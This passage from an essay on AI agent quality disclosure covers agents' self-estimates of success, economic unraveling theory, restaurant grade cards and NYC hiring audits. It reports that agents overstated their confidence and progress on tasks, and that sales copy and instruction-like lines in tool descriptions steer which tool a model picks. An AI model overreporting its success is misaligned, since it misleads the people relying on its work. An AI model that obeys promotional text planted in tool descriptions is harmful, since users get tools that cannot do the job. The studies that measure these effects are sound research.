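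Claude Opus 5 did the opposite and usually guessed more than 10 points too low. That may be a real change, but Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, which left it almost no room to guess too high. On one program where both Sol and Opus 5 did badly, each guessed about 70%, but the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

High accuracy can hide overconfidence in other studies too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 123 answers for which GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. This gap of about 16 points is smaller than those Kaddour and colleagues found, but it is close to the maximum of about 17 points possible at that accuracy. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and reports that they overstated their progress by 10.6 to 22 points late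 in the task.

Discrimination can be much better than in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on hard web-search questions. The confidence models stated at the end of a search had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, probably because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Calibration was bad at both points. The models' stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but they succeeded only about 31% of the time. Like agent B, they gave numbers that were far too high but in a useful order.

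The difference may be partly due to what the agents could observe. The reviewing agents in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues could read code but not run it. When Li and colleagues gave three of their models command-line tasks, in which the agent runs commands and sees the output, final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87.

### Training better estimates

In 2026, several groups tried to train models to judge their own abilities better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model when its decision matched its measured ability worked best. On the whole, the models could still solve the questions they had been able to solve before training.

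A model's overall attempt rate can match its ability even when it misjudges many individual questions. A version of Qwen3-4B that learned from worked examples attempted 82.4% of maths questions and could solve 81.8%. But it decided correctly whether to attempt a question only 79% of the time, because it often attempted questions it could not solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

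Finlay and colleagues trained models to estimate their chance of being right, once before reasoning and again after answering. They trained the first estimate on the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, and the second on whether that particular answer was right. On maths problems, this cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate.

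Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on the outcomes of simulated household tasks, about a fifth of which it completed. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this came from learning that it usually failed, and an agent could achieve the same improvement by stating its average success rate every time. But the agent also got somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures. Among the early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the training method. It improved at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

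These gains carried over only partly to new kinds of task. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on maths or science also made better decisions about programming problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-4B's score for these decisions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 after science training. Maths training helped less with its decisions about science questions, raising the score from 0.42 to 0.51, while training on science itself raised it to 0.64. Of the methods Finlay and colleagues compared, their own had the lowest calibration error on two unfamiliar sets of questions, but not on a third.

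*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tested a larger model, GPT-5.5, with different versions of its surrounding software. The model's estimates of whether it could complete a task improved on tasks from the same family, but on 46 independent tasks the results were compatible with no improvement. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Gani and colleagues treat it as an open question whether self-assessment is a general skill or tied to particular tasks. A provider that trains its agent to judge its own ability to handle leases should therefore check those judgements again on merger agreements.

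An agent's record of past work may be a better guide to what it can do than introspection. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using confidence estimates based on each model's earlier results. Averaged across the models, these estimates had better discrimination and lower calibration error than the alternatives, including asking the model directly, on all nine datasets.

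### Sorting work and choosing agents

Self-estimates are most useful for deciding which of an agent's results to check, repeat or send elsewhere. In the web-search experiment, a buyer who flagged every result with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged results would have been failures. Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B pass maths questions on which it had low confidence to a much larger model, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Passing on the same number of randomly chosen questions raised it to only 72%.

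The same estimates are a poor guide to choosing between agents. A buyer who compared the three models in the SWE-bench Pro experiment by their estimated chances of success would have picked Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest estimates both before and after the work but the lowest success rate. The models were overconfident by different amounts, so 77% from one could not be compared directly with 61% from another.

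A self-estimate also cannot support a success rate on an agent card. Someone has to compare the estimates with actual results to correct them, and a provider that has those results can publish the success rate directly. The correction may also fail when the tasks or the model change. Nobody in these experiments stood to gain from a high estimate, but a provider could benefit from one. Because it writes its agent's instructions, it could tell the agent to state 99% every time, which would make the estimate no more credible than the rest of the card.

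A law firm that sends one agent fifty leases a week could still ask for an estimate with each summary and have a lawyer read the ten summaries with the lowest estimates. The contract planner, however, had only one contract and no history with the agent it hired. If that agent had estimated 85%, the planner could not have known whether this was high for that agent or, as with agent B, the number it gave when it was wrong.

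## The argument that good agents will prove their quality unasked

A buyer who can rerun a provider's published test does not have to trust the provider's reported result. Economists call a claim verifiable if the seller can withhold the evidence for it but cannot fake that evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that when claims are verifiable, under certain conditions, all but the worst sellers will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Grossman studied a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

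### How silence loses its value

Suppose there are five equally common types of agent, which succeed on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tasks. A correct result is still worth $1, so buyers will pay 1 cent per task for each percentage point of an agent's expected success rate. Each provider knows its agent's success rate and can prove it for free.

At first, buyers cannot tell the agents apart and pay the average, 70 cents, for each. The providers of the 80% and 90% agents can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then know that any agent without proof is one of the three weakest, and they pay only 60 cents for it. Now the 70% agent's provider gains by proving its quality. The remaining two average 55%, so the 60% agent's provider does the same. Only the worst agent is left without proof, and it earns 50 cents, the same as it would have earned with proof. Economists call this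 process unraveling. Buyers and providers who think it through can reach the same result without going through the rounds.

A seller gains nothing by making a vague claim. Grossman gives the example of a box that might hold anything from no apples to 100. If the seller says it holds "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, buyers should assume that an agent advertised as "at least 70% reliable" is exactly 70% reliable.

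In Milgrom's proof, each of the five providers can earn at least what its agent is worth by proving that worth, so together they must earn at least 350 cents. Buyers whose beliefs are right on average will pay exactly 350 cents in total. No provider can therefore earn more than its agent is worth, so none gains by keeping quiet.

The argument has five premises:

1. Sellers can prove their quality.
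2. Proof costs nothing.
3. Buyers know that the seller has the evidence.
4. All buyers rank quality the same way.
5. Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

### Without proof, the lemons problem returns

If no provider can prove anything, all five agents earn 70 cents and the best ones may leave, which is Akerlof's lemons problem. Buyers reason equally well in Akerlof's model and Grossman's. The outcomes differ because only Grossman's sellers can prove their quality, and they can do it for free.

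*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) fits Grossman's sellers and the used-car market into a single model. In both cases, the best sellers leave the pool of sellers that buyers can't tell apart, the average quality of the pool falls, and the next best leave too. Grossman's sellers leave by proving their quality, and then sell at full value. The owner of a good used car can leave only by keeping the car, and so gives up selling it to someone who values it 50% more than the owner does.

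Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. AI agents' claims fall somewhere between the two. "Summarises leases accurately" is closer to the doctor's claim, and "summarised 182 of these 200 leases correctly" is closer to the diamond's weight. But buyers want to know how the agent will do on their own leases, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that benchmark scores have well-documented limits when applied to real work. Grossman's buyer can also confirm the number of apples in a box by opening it, but an agent's buyer cannot confirm a success rate from one summary.

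Some methods do make individual results easier to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) suggests demanding evidence with each answer, having other agents challenge it, and recording where the information came from. The contract planner would have been better off if its summary had quoted the clause it described, though the quotation would have supported only that answer.

A provider may also be able to prove only part of what matters. If only tests on short contracts are convincing, unraveling will reveal how well each agent handles short contracts. For long contracts, buyers will still have to pay all agents a price based on average quality, except to the extent that performance on short contracts predicts performance on long ones.

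When quality is too costly to prove but failures are easy to see, Grossman argued that the seller can offer a full warranty instead. Buyers can treat anything less as a sign that the product is bad, so by the same reasoning as before, even a seller without competitors will offer a full warranty. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more often. For agents, warranties work only if someone notices the failures.

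### When proof costs money

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who have to pay to disclose their quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and proof costs 0.1. A seller at some quality *t* is indifferent between proving it and staying silent. Sellers below *t* stay silent, so buyers pay each of them the group's average quality, *t*/2. A seller at *t* would net *t* − 0.1 by proving it. Setting the two equal gives *t* = 0.2, so the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and each receives 0.1. A seller with a quality of 0.15 would net only 0.05 by proving it.

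The threshold is always twice the test's cost per task, so the volume of work matters. Suppose preparing and marking a test costs $2,000. If every provider handles 20,000 tasks, the test costs 10 cents a task and agents below 20% stay silent. At 200,000 tasks it costs one cent, and only agents below 2% stay silent. At 4,000 tasks it costs 50 cents, and even the provider of a perfect agent gains nothing by proving its quality. Small providers may therefore stay silent however good their agents are. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models certification of AI agents, also finds a cutoff below which agents do not certify, and warns that a needlessly costly standard can become a barrier to entry.

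Besides paying for the test, a provider that publishes its failures gives rivals and litigants information they can use against it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public agencies about their AI systems, lists legal risk and competitive pressure among the influences on voluntary disclosure.

A cost does not always keep sellers silent, as Bertomeu and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a certifier takes 10% of the seller's price instead of a flat 0.1. The best of the silent sellers, with quality *t*, would earn only *t*/2 by staying silent but would keep 0.9*t* by proving its quality. It therefore does so, and so does the next one down. A flat fee deters weak sellers because it takes a larger share of what they earn.

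Jovanovic concludes that markets produce too much disclosure and that the government should subsidise sales made without it. In the example above, four fifths of sellers each spend 0.1 on proof, an average of 0.08 across all sellers. If every item would have sold anyway to buyers who value it equally, this spending only shifts income from weak sellers to good ones. Jovanovic warns that the conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

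Later work qualifies this verdict. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) agree that there is too much disclosure when everyone's gains are counted, but find too little from the consumers' point of view. In *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, Celik (2013) finds too little even when everyone's gains are counted, if some products are so bad that nobody wants them or if buyers expect mostly low quality. Directories of tools and agents could meet both conditions, since more than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample did not start.

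Jovanovic's conclusion is also less convincing if proof gives providers a reason to improve their agents. In Mittal's example, no provider spends the 10 cents a task that would raise its agent's reliability from 55% to 92%. If a provider could prove the improvement for another 10 cents a task, it would net 72 cents a task instead of 55. The money spent on proof is not wasted in that case, because the provider would not have improved the agent without it.

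### When some sellers have no evidence

In Milgrom's basic model, buyers can tell when a seller is withholding information. Dye (1985) dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would cost nothing to publish. In his model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news.

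Suppose that 20% of sellers have no evidence and that quality again ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The sellers without evidence average 0.5. Among the rest, those below some threshold *t* stay silent. They make up 0.8*t* of all sellers and average *t*/2. Silence is worth the average quality of the two groups combined:

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*t*)

An informed seller at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this must equal *t*. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) restates this condition in general form. Here it simplifies to 4*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 0.31.

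About 25% of all sellers now hide bad results, more than the 20% who have no results to show. Both groups get 0.31, although the hiders' average quality is about 0.15 and the others' is 0.5, so the concealment lowers what sellers without results receive.

The process stops early even if only a few sellers have no evidence. If 1% have none, informed sellers below 0.09 can stay silent because buyers can't tell them from the uninformed ones. If half have none, the threshold is 0.41, and if 90% have none, it is 0.49, so buyers treat a silent seller as almost average. The two obstacles together keep more sellers silent than either does alone. With 20% of sellers uninformed and a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.42 according to Bertomeu and colleagues' equation for the combined case, and more than half of all sellers stay silent.

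This is probably the least realistic of the five premises for AI agents today. Many providers have probably never measured their agents, and nothing on an agent card shows which ones have. *Disclosure or Marketing?* also mentions that vendors depend on other companies' foundation models and may have limited insight into their own systems. A provider can therefore plausibly say it does not know how often its agent misreads a clause, even if it has tested the agent and the agent failed.

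Honest providers with no test results would like to prove that they have none. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) assumes that a private auditor could not establish this, although the state might, since it can compel testimony and demand documents. The problem seems worse for software, because a provider can test an agent overnight and delete the results.

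A provider may also have more results than it shows. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's results. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. To correct for this selection, the buyer must know how many results there are. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) warns that AI companies can choose which benchmark results to disclose, and outsiders often do not know how many tests the companies ran.

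### Deciding whether to test

Dye's model takes the number of uninformed sellers as given, but a provider can choose whether to find out how good its agent is. Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (working paper 1984, published 1985) examines this choice. Polinsky and Shavell describe the paper as covering the case where acquiring the information is free.

If no seller has tested, buyers value a seller that reports no result at 0.5. A seller that tests secretly can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. The result is above 0.5 half the time, by an average of 0.25, so the seller gains 0.125 on average from testing. If testing is free, every seller will test. Buyers will come to expect this, and unraveling will then reveal everyone's quality.

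Now suppose the law makes sellers disclose every test result, and that it can be enforced. Buyers can then be sure that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay that seller 0.5. A seller who tests would also get 0.5 on average, minus the cost of testing. If testing has even a tiny cost, no seller tests, and a law meant to inform buyers gives them no information.

At higher costs, a voluntary market can settle with either no sellers testing or all of them testing. Suppose a test costs 0.2. If nobody tests, a secret test is worth only 0.125, less than it costs, so nobody starts. If everybody tests, buyers assume that a seller without results has the lowest possible quality. A seller that skips the test then gets nothing, while one that tests can expect 0.5 minus the cost, or 0.3. The market in AI agents looks more like the first case. That could change if enough large buyers began to ask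 for results, even if tests became no cheaper.

Whether more testing is desirable depends on what people do with the results. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that can raise an item's value from information that only lets people learn its value earlier. In that model, voluntary disclosure gives sellers too strong an incentive to acquire information, and requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. In the example just given, testing has no social benefit because every item sells either way and the tests only change who gets paid.

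Polinsky and Shavell consider product risks, where information helps consumers avoid products that would harm them. In this case, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results that firms would have hidden, but it also makes firms test less, so some good results go undiscovered. Firms still test to some extent because the results help them set prices. But if demand is linear, the information is worth only half as much to them as to society. Letting firms hide bad results partly makes up for this by making tests more valuable to them. The choice of rule does not matter if firms must compensate consumers for every harm, because consumers then have no reason to care about the risk.

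Providers of AI agents also have reason to test because failures show them what to fix. A disclosure rule would therefore probably not stop testing altogether, but it could discourage tests that a provider expected to go badly. Providers can also choose an easy test. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard.

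### When buyers want different things

Unraveling starts with the best seller, so it works only if buyers agree on which seller is best. Suppose half of all buyers want an agent that flags every doubtful clause, and the other half want one that gives a quick, definite answer. Each buyer would pay 90 cents for the preferred kind and 50 cents for the other. A provider that reveals which kind it has can charge 90 cents to half the buyers or 50 cents to all of them. If it says nothing and both kinds are equally common, every buyer will pay 70 cents. If running costs are negligible, both kinds of provider earn most by staying silent, and buyers have no reason to take that silence as a sign of low quality.

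Competition can discourage disclosure too. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that when products have several attributes and consumers' tastes differ, a high-quality firm may choose not to disclose its quality even when disclosure is free. Better-informed consumers may become more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to charge less.

Buyers of agents probably agree that accuracy is good, since nobody prefers a wrong summary. They are less likely to agree on caution, tone or the trade-off between speed and thoroughness. Even buyers who want accuracy may disagree about which agent is more accurate, because one may be better on leases and another on merger agreements. A single average score would not help either kind of buyer.

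### When buyers overlook silence

Weak sellers have a reason to stay quiet if some buyers do not notice that a seller has left out information about quality. In the example with five agents, suppose half the buyers assume that a silent agent is average and pay 70 cents. The other half work out that only the 50% and 60% agents are silent and pay 55 cents. A silent provider now earns 62.5 cents a task on average, so the 60% agent's provider has no reason to disclose, though the 70% agent's provider still does. The buyers who overlooked the silence pay 70 cents for agents that are worth 55 on average. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) likewise finds that a firm is less likely to disclose unwelcome facts about its product when more consumers are unaware of the possible problem.

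An agent card looks complete without a success rate, so the omission is very easy to overlook. When a language model chooses between two cards, no blank field marks what is missing, and the model's instructions may not mention evidence.

Grossman suggests that when a few specific facts matter, the buyer should ask for them. An orchestrator could ask every candidate for its success rate on a stated type of contract and for the test that produced it, and treat any agent that gave no answer as one of the worst. But that inference is correct only if providers have results to show. As long as most providers have never tested their agents, the rule would also turn away many good ones.

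## Whether sellers disclose and buyers distrust silence

Unraveling happens only if sellers with decent results show them and buyers think less of sellers who show nothing. Economists have tested both behaviors in the laboratory and in real markets, and researchers have recently begun to test how language models choose as buyers.

### A guessing game

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game much like the example of the five agents. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when they guess accurately, and senders earn more when the guess is high. If everyone reasons as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, every sender with a 2 or higher will show it, and receivers will take silence to mean 1.

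In the experiment, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected, and found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. How much senders withheld depended strongly on those beliefs, so they understood that silence would benefit them. When buyers trust silence this much, unraveling stops before it reaches the weaker sellers, whose quality a buyer most needs to know.

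The receivers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback. Buyers in a real market get such feedback only if they buy often and can tell afterwards how good their purchase was. The law firm that checks some of its fifty weekly summaries could learn how agents without published results tend to perform, but a buyer who hires one agent and never checks its work could not. A VoxEU column on disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence implies.

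### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

For many years, health inspectors in Los Angeles County scored every restaurant, but customers rarely learned the results. Clean restaurants had a reason to publish their scores, and if Grossman's argument held, the rest would have followed. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that a restaurant's revenue during that period did not change when its hygiene score did.

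In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded with a rule that took effect in January 1998. Inspectors began leaving a standard card at every restaurant they visited, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Each city in the county could decide whether its restaurants had to display the card, so for some months posting was compulsory in some places and voluntary in others.

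Customers responded to grades where restaurants had to post them. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. After adjusting for two changes in the scoring rules, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points on average.

In the cities where posting was voluntary, scores rose by almost as much, 3.25 points. Unraveling could explain the rise, but so could restaurants preparing for their own city to make posting compulsory, so Jin and Leslie do not treat the result as strong evidence for or against the theory.

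In those cities, revenue rose 3.3% at restaurants that had received an A, and Jin and Leslie could not detect any difference between them and restaurants that had received a B or a C. They suggest that news reports had led customers to think every restaurant had to post its card, so customers assumed that a restaurant without one was still waiting for its inspection. A restaurant with a B could then hide its card and pass for one that might deserve an A. If this explanation is right, customers did notice the missing cards and drew a sensible conclusion from a mistaken belief about the rules. This would be the problem Dye described, in which sellers with bad news hide among sellers with no news.

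### Whether the grades prevented illness

Jin and Leslie also reported that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. That figure made the Los Angeles cards the standard example of successful disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the figure in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting such grades elsewhere.

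The original data ran from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before the original data began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived. They also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties and found nearly the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its restaurant grading.

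In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the cards' benefits might have spread to neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) find this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The drop was about the same size throughout a region of over 55,000 square miles in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had reached most restaurants. The outbreak had a known regional cause. Investigators traced much of it to one large egg ranch, and farms across the state then tightened their safety rules.

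Ho and colleagues make the stronger case, so the 20% figure is not a safe basis for policy. But their work does not prove that the cards had no effect on health. Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, so one outbreak can hide a real improvement. In an earlier summary, they acknowledged that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the higher scores are harder to interpret without the health result. Before the cards, scores were spread smoothly. Afterwards, there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They had relied heavily on the hospital figures to show that kitchens had also become cleaner. Without those figures,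 it is much less clear how much restaurants improved and how much more generous inspectors became.

### Other markets

The economists Dranove and Jin review this kind of evidence from health care, education, finance and consumer goods in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). Voluntary disclosure is common in these markets but seldom complete. Mathios's 2000 study of salad dressings is one of the clearest cases. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them but most of the fattier ones did not. When the fattiest dressings had to carry labels too, their sales fell. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about bottles without a label, although they could see from other bottles on the shelf that labels were possible.

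Making sellers disclose has had mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards for nursing homes led patients to choose better ones, but the effect was minimal. School grades affected nearby house prices until people saw how much the grades varied from year to year.

Dranove and co-authors concluded in 2003 that report cards for heart surgery had made patients worse off overall, because hospitals became choosier about whom they operated on. A provider of AI agents could likewise turn away long or badly scanned contracts that might lower its published success rate. This would sometimes help buyers, since a refusal is better than a wrong summary. But the average success rate would no longer show how the agent handled hard contracts.

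### How language models choose

Language models could be better buyers than people in one respect, since a model can read every description in a list without getting bored. But it may not give evidence more weight than promotion.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools, but added a sentence to one tool's description that called it the most effective tool for the purpose and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven. The added sentence is partly an instruction, though, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than relying on the claim about effectiveness.

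Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, used ordinary sales copy instead, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, read a user's request and two tool descriptions, then chose one tool. Wang ran every pair in both orders. Some descriptions contained one kind of praise: a superlative, a claim of popularity, an endorsement by unnamed experts or a promise of delighted users. Combining all four raised the tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

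Other descriptions included a fact that a buyer could check, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km". This raised the tool's share by 28 points for nano and about 40 for mini. A single superlative raised it by 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. For both models, the difference between the effects of the fact and the superlative was well within the margin of error.

Tools described without a specification therefore lost business to tools described with one, and in that limited sense the models penalised silence. But a provider with nothing to specify could win back as much business by calling its tool world-class. Unraveling can start only if evidence wins a provider more business than unsupported praise does, and with these two models it did not. In Wang's earlier exploratory trials on several models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to sales copy changed the models' choices by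 only two points, so the false evidence neither helped nor hurt the tool much.

The order of the list also had a large effect, especially when the models had little else to choose by. When the two descriptions were identical, the tool listed first won about 86% of the trials. Faghih and colleagues had found the same preference in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, favoured the second position in Wang's exploratory trials. Praise could also overcome a poor position. When a tool with all four kinds of praise was listed second, nano still chose it 98% of the time and mini 82%.

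Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. They never picked one that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from zero to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, where one tool had a 5 MB limit and the other a 2 GB limit. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

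Nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the limits and the praise appeared together in ordinary sentences. Removing the praise raised this to 84%, and also presenting the limits as separate fields raised it to 88%. Nano could evidently compare the numbers, and most of the improvement came from removing the praise.

Wang's figures are provisional. Two raters still have to confirm that none of the praise contained checkable claims, and Wang recorded the plan in the project's own repository rather than with an outside registry. Wang added the analyses of numerical limits after seeing the data. The main effect held in three further types of task reserved for a final test, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect in those tasks.

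The larger uncertainty is whether the strongest current models behave like two small ones choosing between paired tools. In the exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promoted tool 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time, so susceptibility varies between models. But a provider does not know which model will read its description, and adding praise takes almost no effort.

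### What agent developers leave out

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information for each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The missing share was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their work (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

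The index uses "None found" when a search turned up no public information and "None" when the researchers confirmed that something did not exist. "None found" for outside testing could therefore mean that nobody tested the agent or that the developer kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues also recorded only information specific to the agent, so a developer that relied on OpenAI's published tests of the underlying model would still have gaps in its entry. This is reasonable because those tests did not cover the finished agent.

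One of the eight fields lists known security incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that there were none to list. Staufer and colleagues found reported incidents or concerns for eight of the 30 agents, so at most 22 of the empty entries are in this field. In the other seven fields, at least 113 of the 210 entries (54%) are empty.

Only nine of the 30 agents had published results on capability benchmarks, which are the closest evidence in the index for a claim like "summarises indemnification clauses". The index concentrates on well-known products and leaves out specialised agents, including those for legal work. The many small providers in public directories probably publish less.

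The same companies do disclose some things. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents had documented compliance with some standard, often one for information security. Corporate customers routinely ask suppliers for such paperwork before signing a contract, which may be why it exists. If so, more requests from buyers for test results would lead developers to disclose more of them.

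### The hiring audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that compels disclosure. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tools each year for bias by sex and race, and must publish a summary of the results.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. The students found 18 audits, and 13 employers had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants.

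Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted audits, and nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might use one and believe the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law. No public list shows which employers use which tools. If the law covered 10% of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that almost half of those covered had complied. If it covered 60%, about 8% would have complied.

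The published audits had suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. Wright and colleagues suggest that the employers' discretion could explain this too, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. But a job applicant who found no audit could not conclude that a particular employer had a bad result, because most of the employers that published nothing may have had nothing to report.

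### What compulsory disclosure can fix

Los Angeles and New York both made disclosure compulsory, but silence was easy to interpret only in Los Angeles. The county inspected every restaurant itself, so it knew which ones had a card. Once a city had made posting compulsory and its restaurants had been inspected, a window without a card meant that the restaurant was breaking the rule. Matthews and Postlewaite found that when a law requires only publication, sellers can comply by never testing. The county avoided this weakness by requiring the measurement too.

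A comparable rule for AI agents would have to cover every agent offered for a given type of work, and providers could not exempt themselves. Each agent card would state a success rate on a common test or the words "not tested". This would at least separate agents that were never tested from those whose providers withheld a bad result. A provider that wrote "not tested" while hiding a bad result would be making a false statement, which a regulator could punish, rather than leaving an ambiguous gap. The false statement would be difficult to prove if the provider had deleted the files.

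Requiring sellers to publish a figure would not make it accurate. In Los Angeles, public officials who graded restaurants seem to have raised scores of 89 to 90, even though they had no stake in the businesses. A pass mark of 90% for AI agents would similarly tempt markers to find one more acceptable answer for an agent that scored 89%. Publishing the score instead of a letter grade would weaken that temptation because no single point would matter as much.

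A regulator could also enforce the rule only against providers it could find. Restaurants are easy to find because they have street addresses and need permission to operate, but an anonymous provider can publish an agent card on a new domain in another country in an afternoon.

### Buyers built to notice silence

The builder of an orchestrator can decide how it treats an agent card without test results, a control no one has over human shoppers. There is only weak evidence that telling the model to be suspicious works. In Wang's exploratory trials, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool worked better, lowering its share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Wang's main comparisons did not include a field left visibly empty, so how models would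 react to one is unknown.

Before any model reads the cards, a short program could look for a success rate in each one, remove the sales copy, shuffle the order and assign a stated value to any agent that gave no evidence. The program would never overlook missing evidence, whereas the receivers in the guessing game sometimes did.

It is hard to choose a value that does not lead buyers to reject good agents whose providers have never tested them. A directory could give tasks with known answers to 50 randomly chosen agents that had published nothing, and use their average success rate for all the other agents that had published nothing. With 20 tasks each, the directory would have 1,000 answers to mark, and every buyer who used it would benefit.

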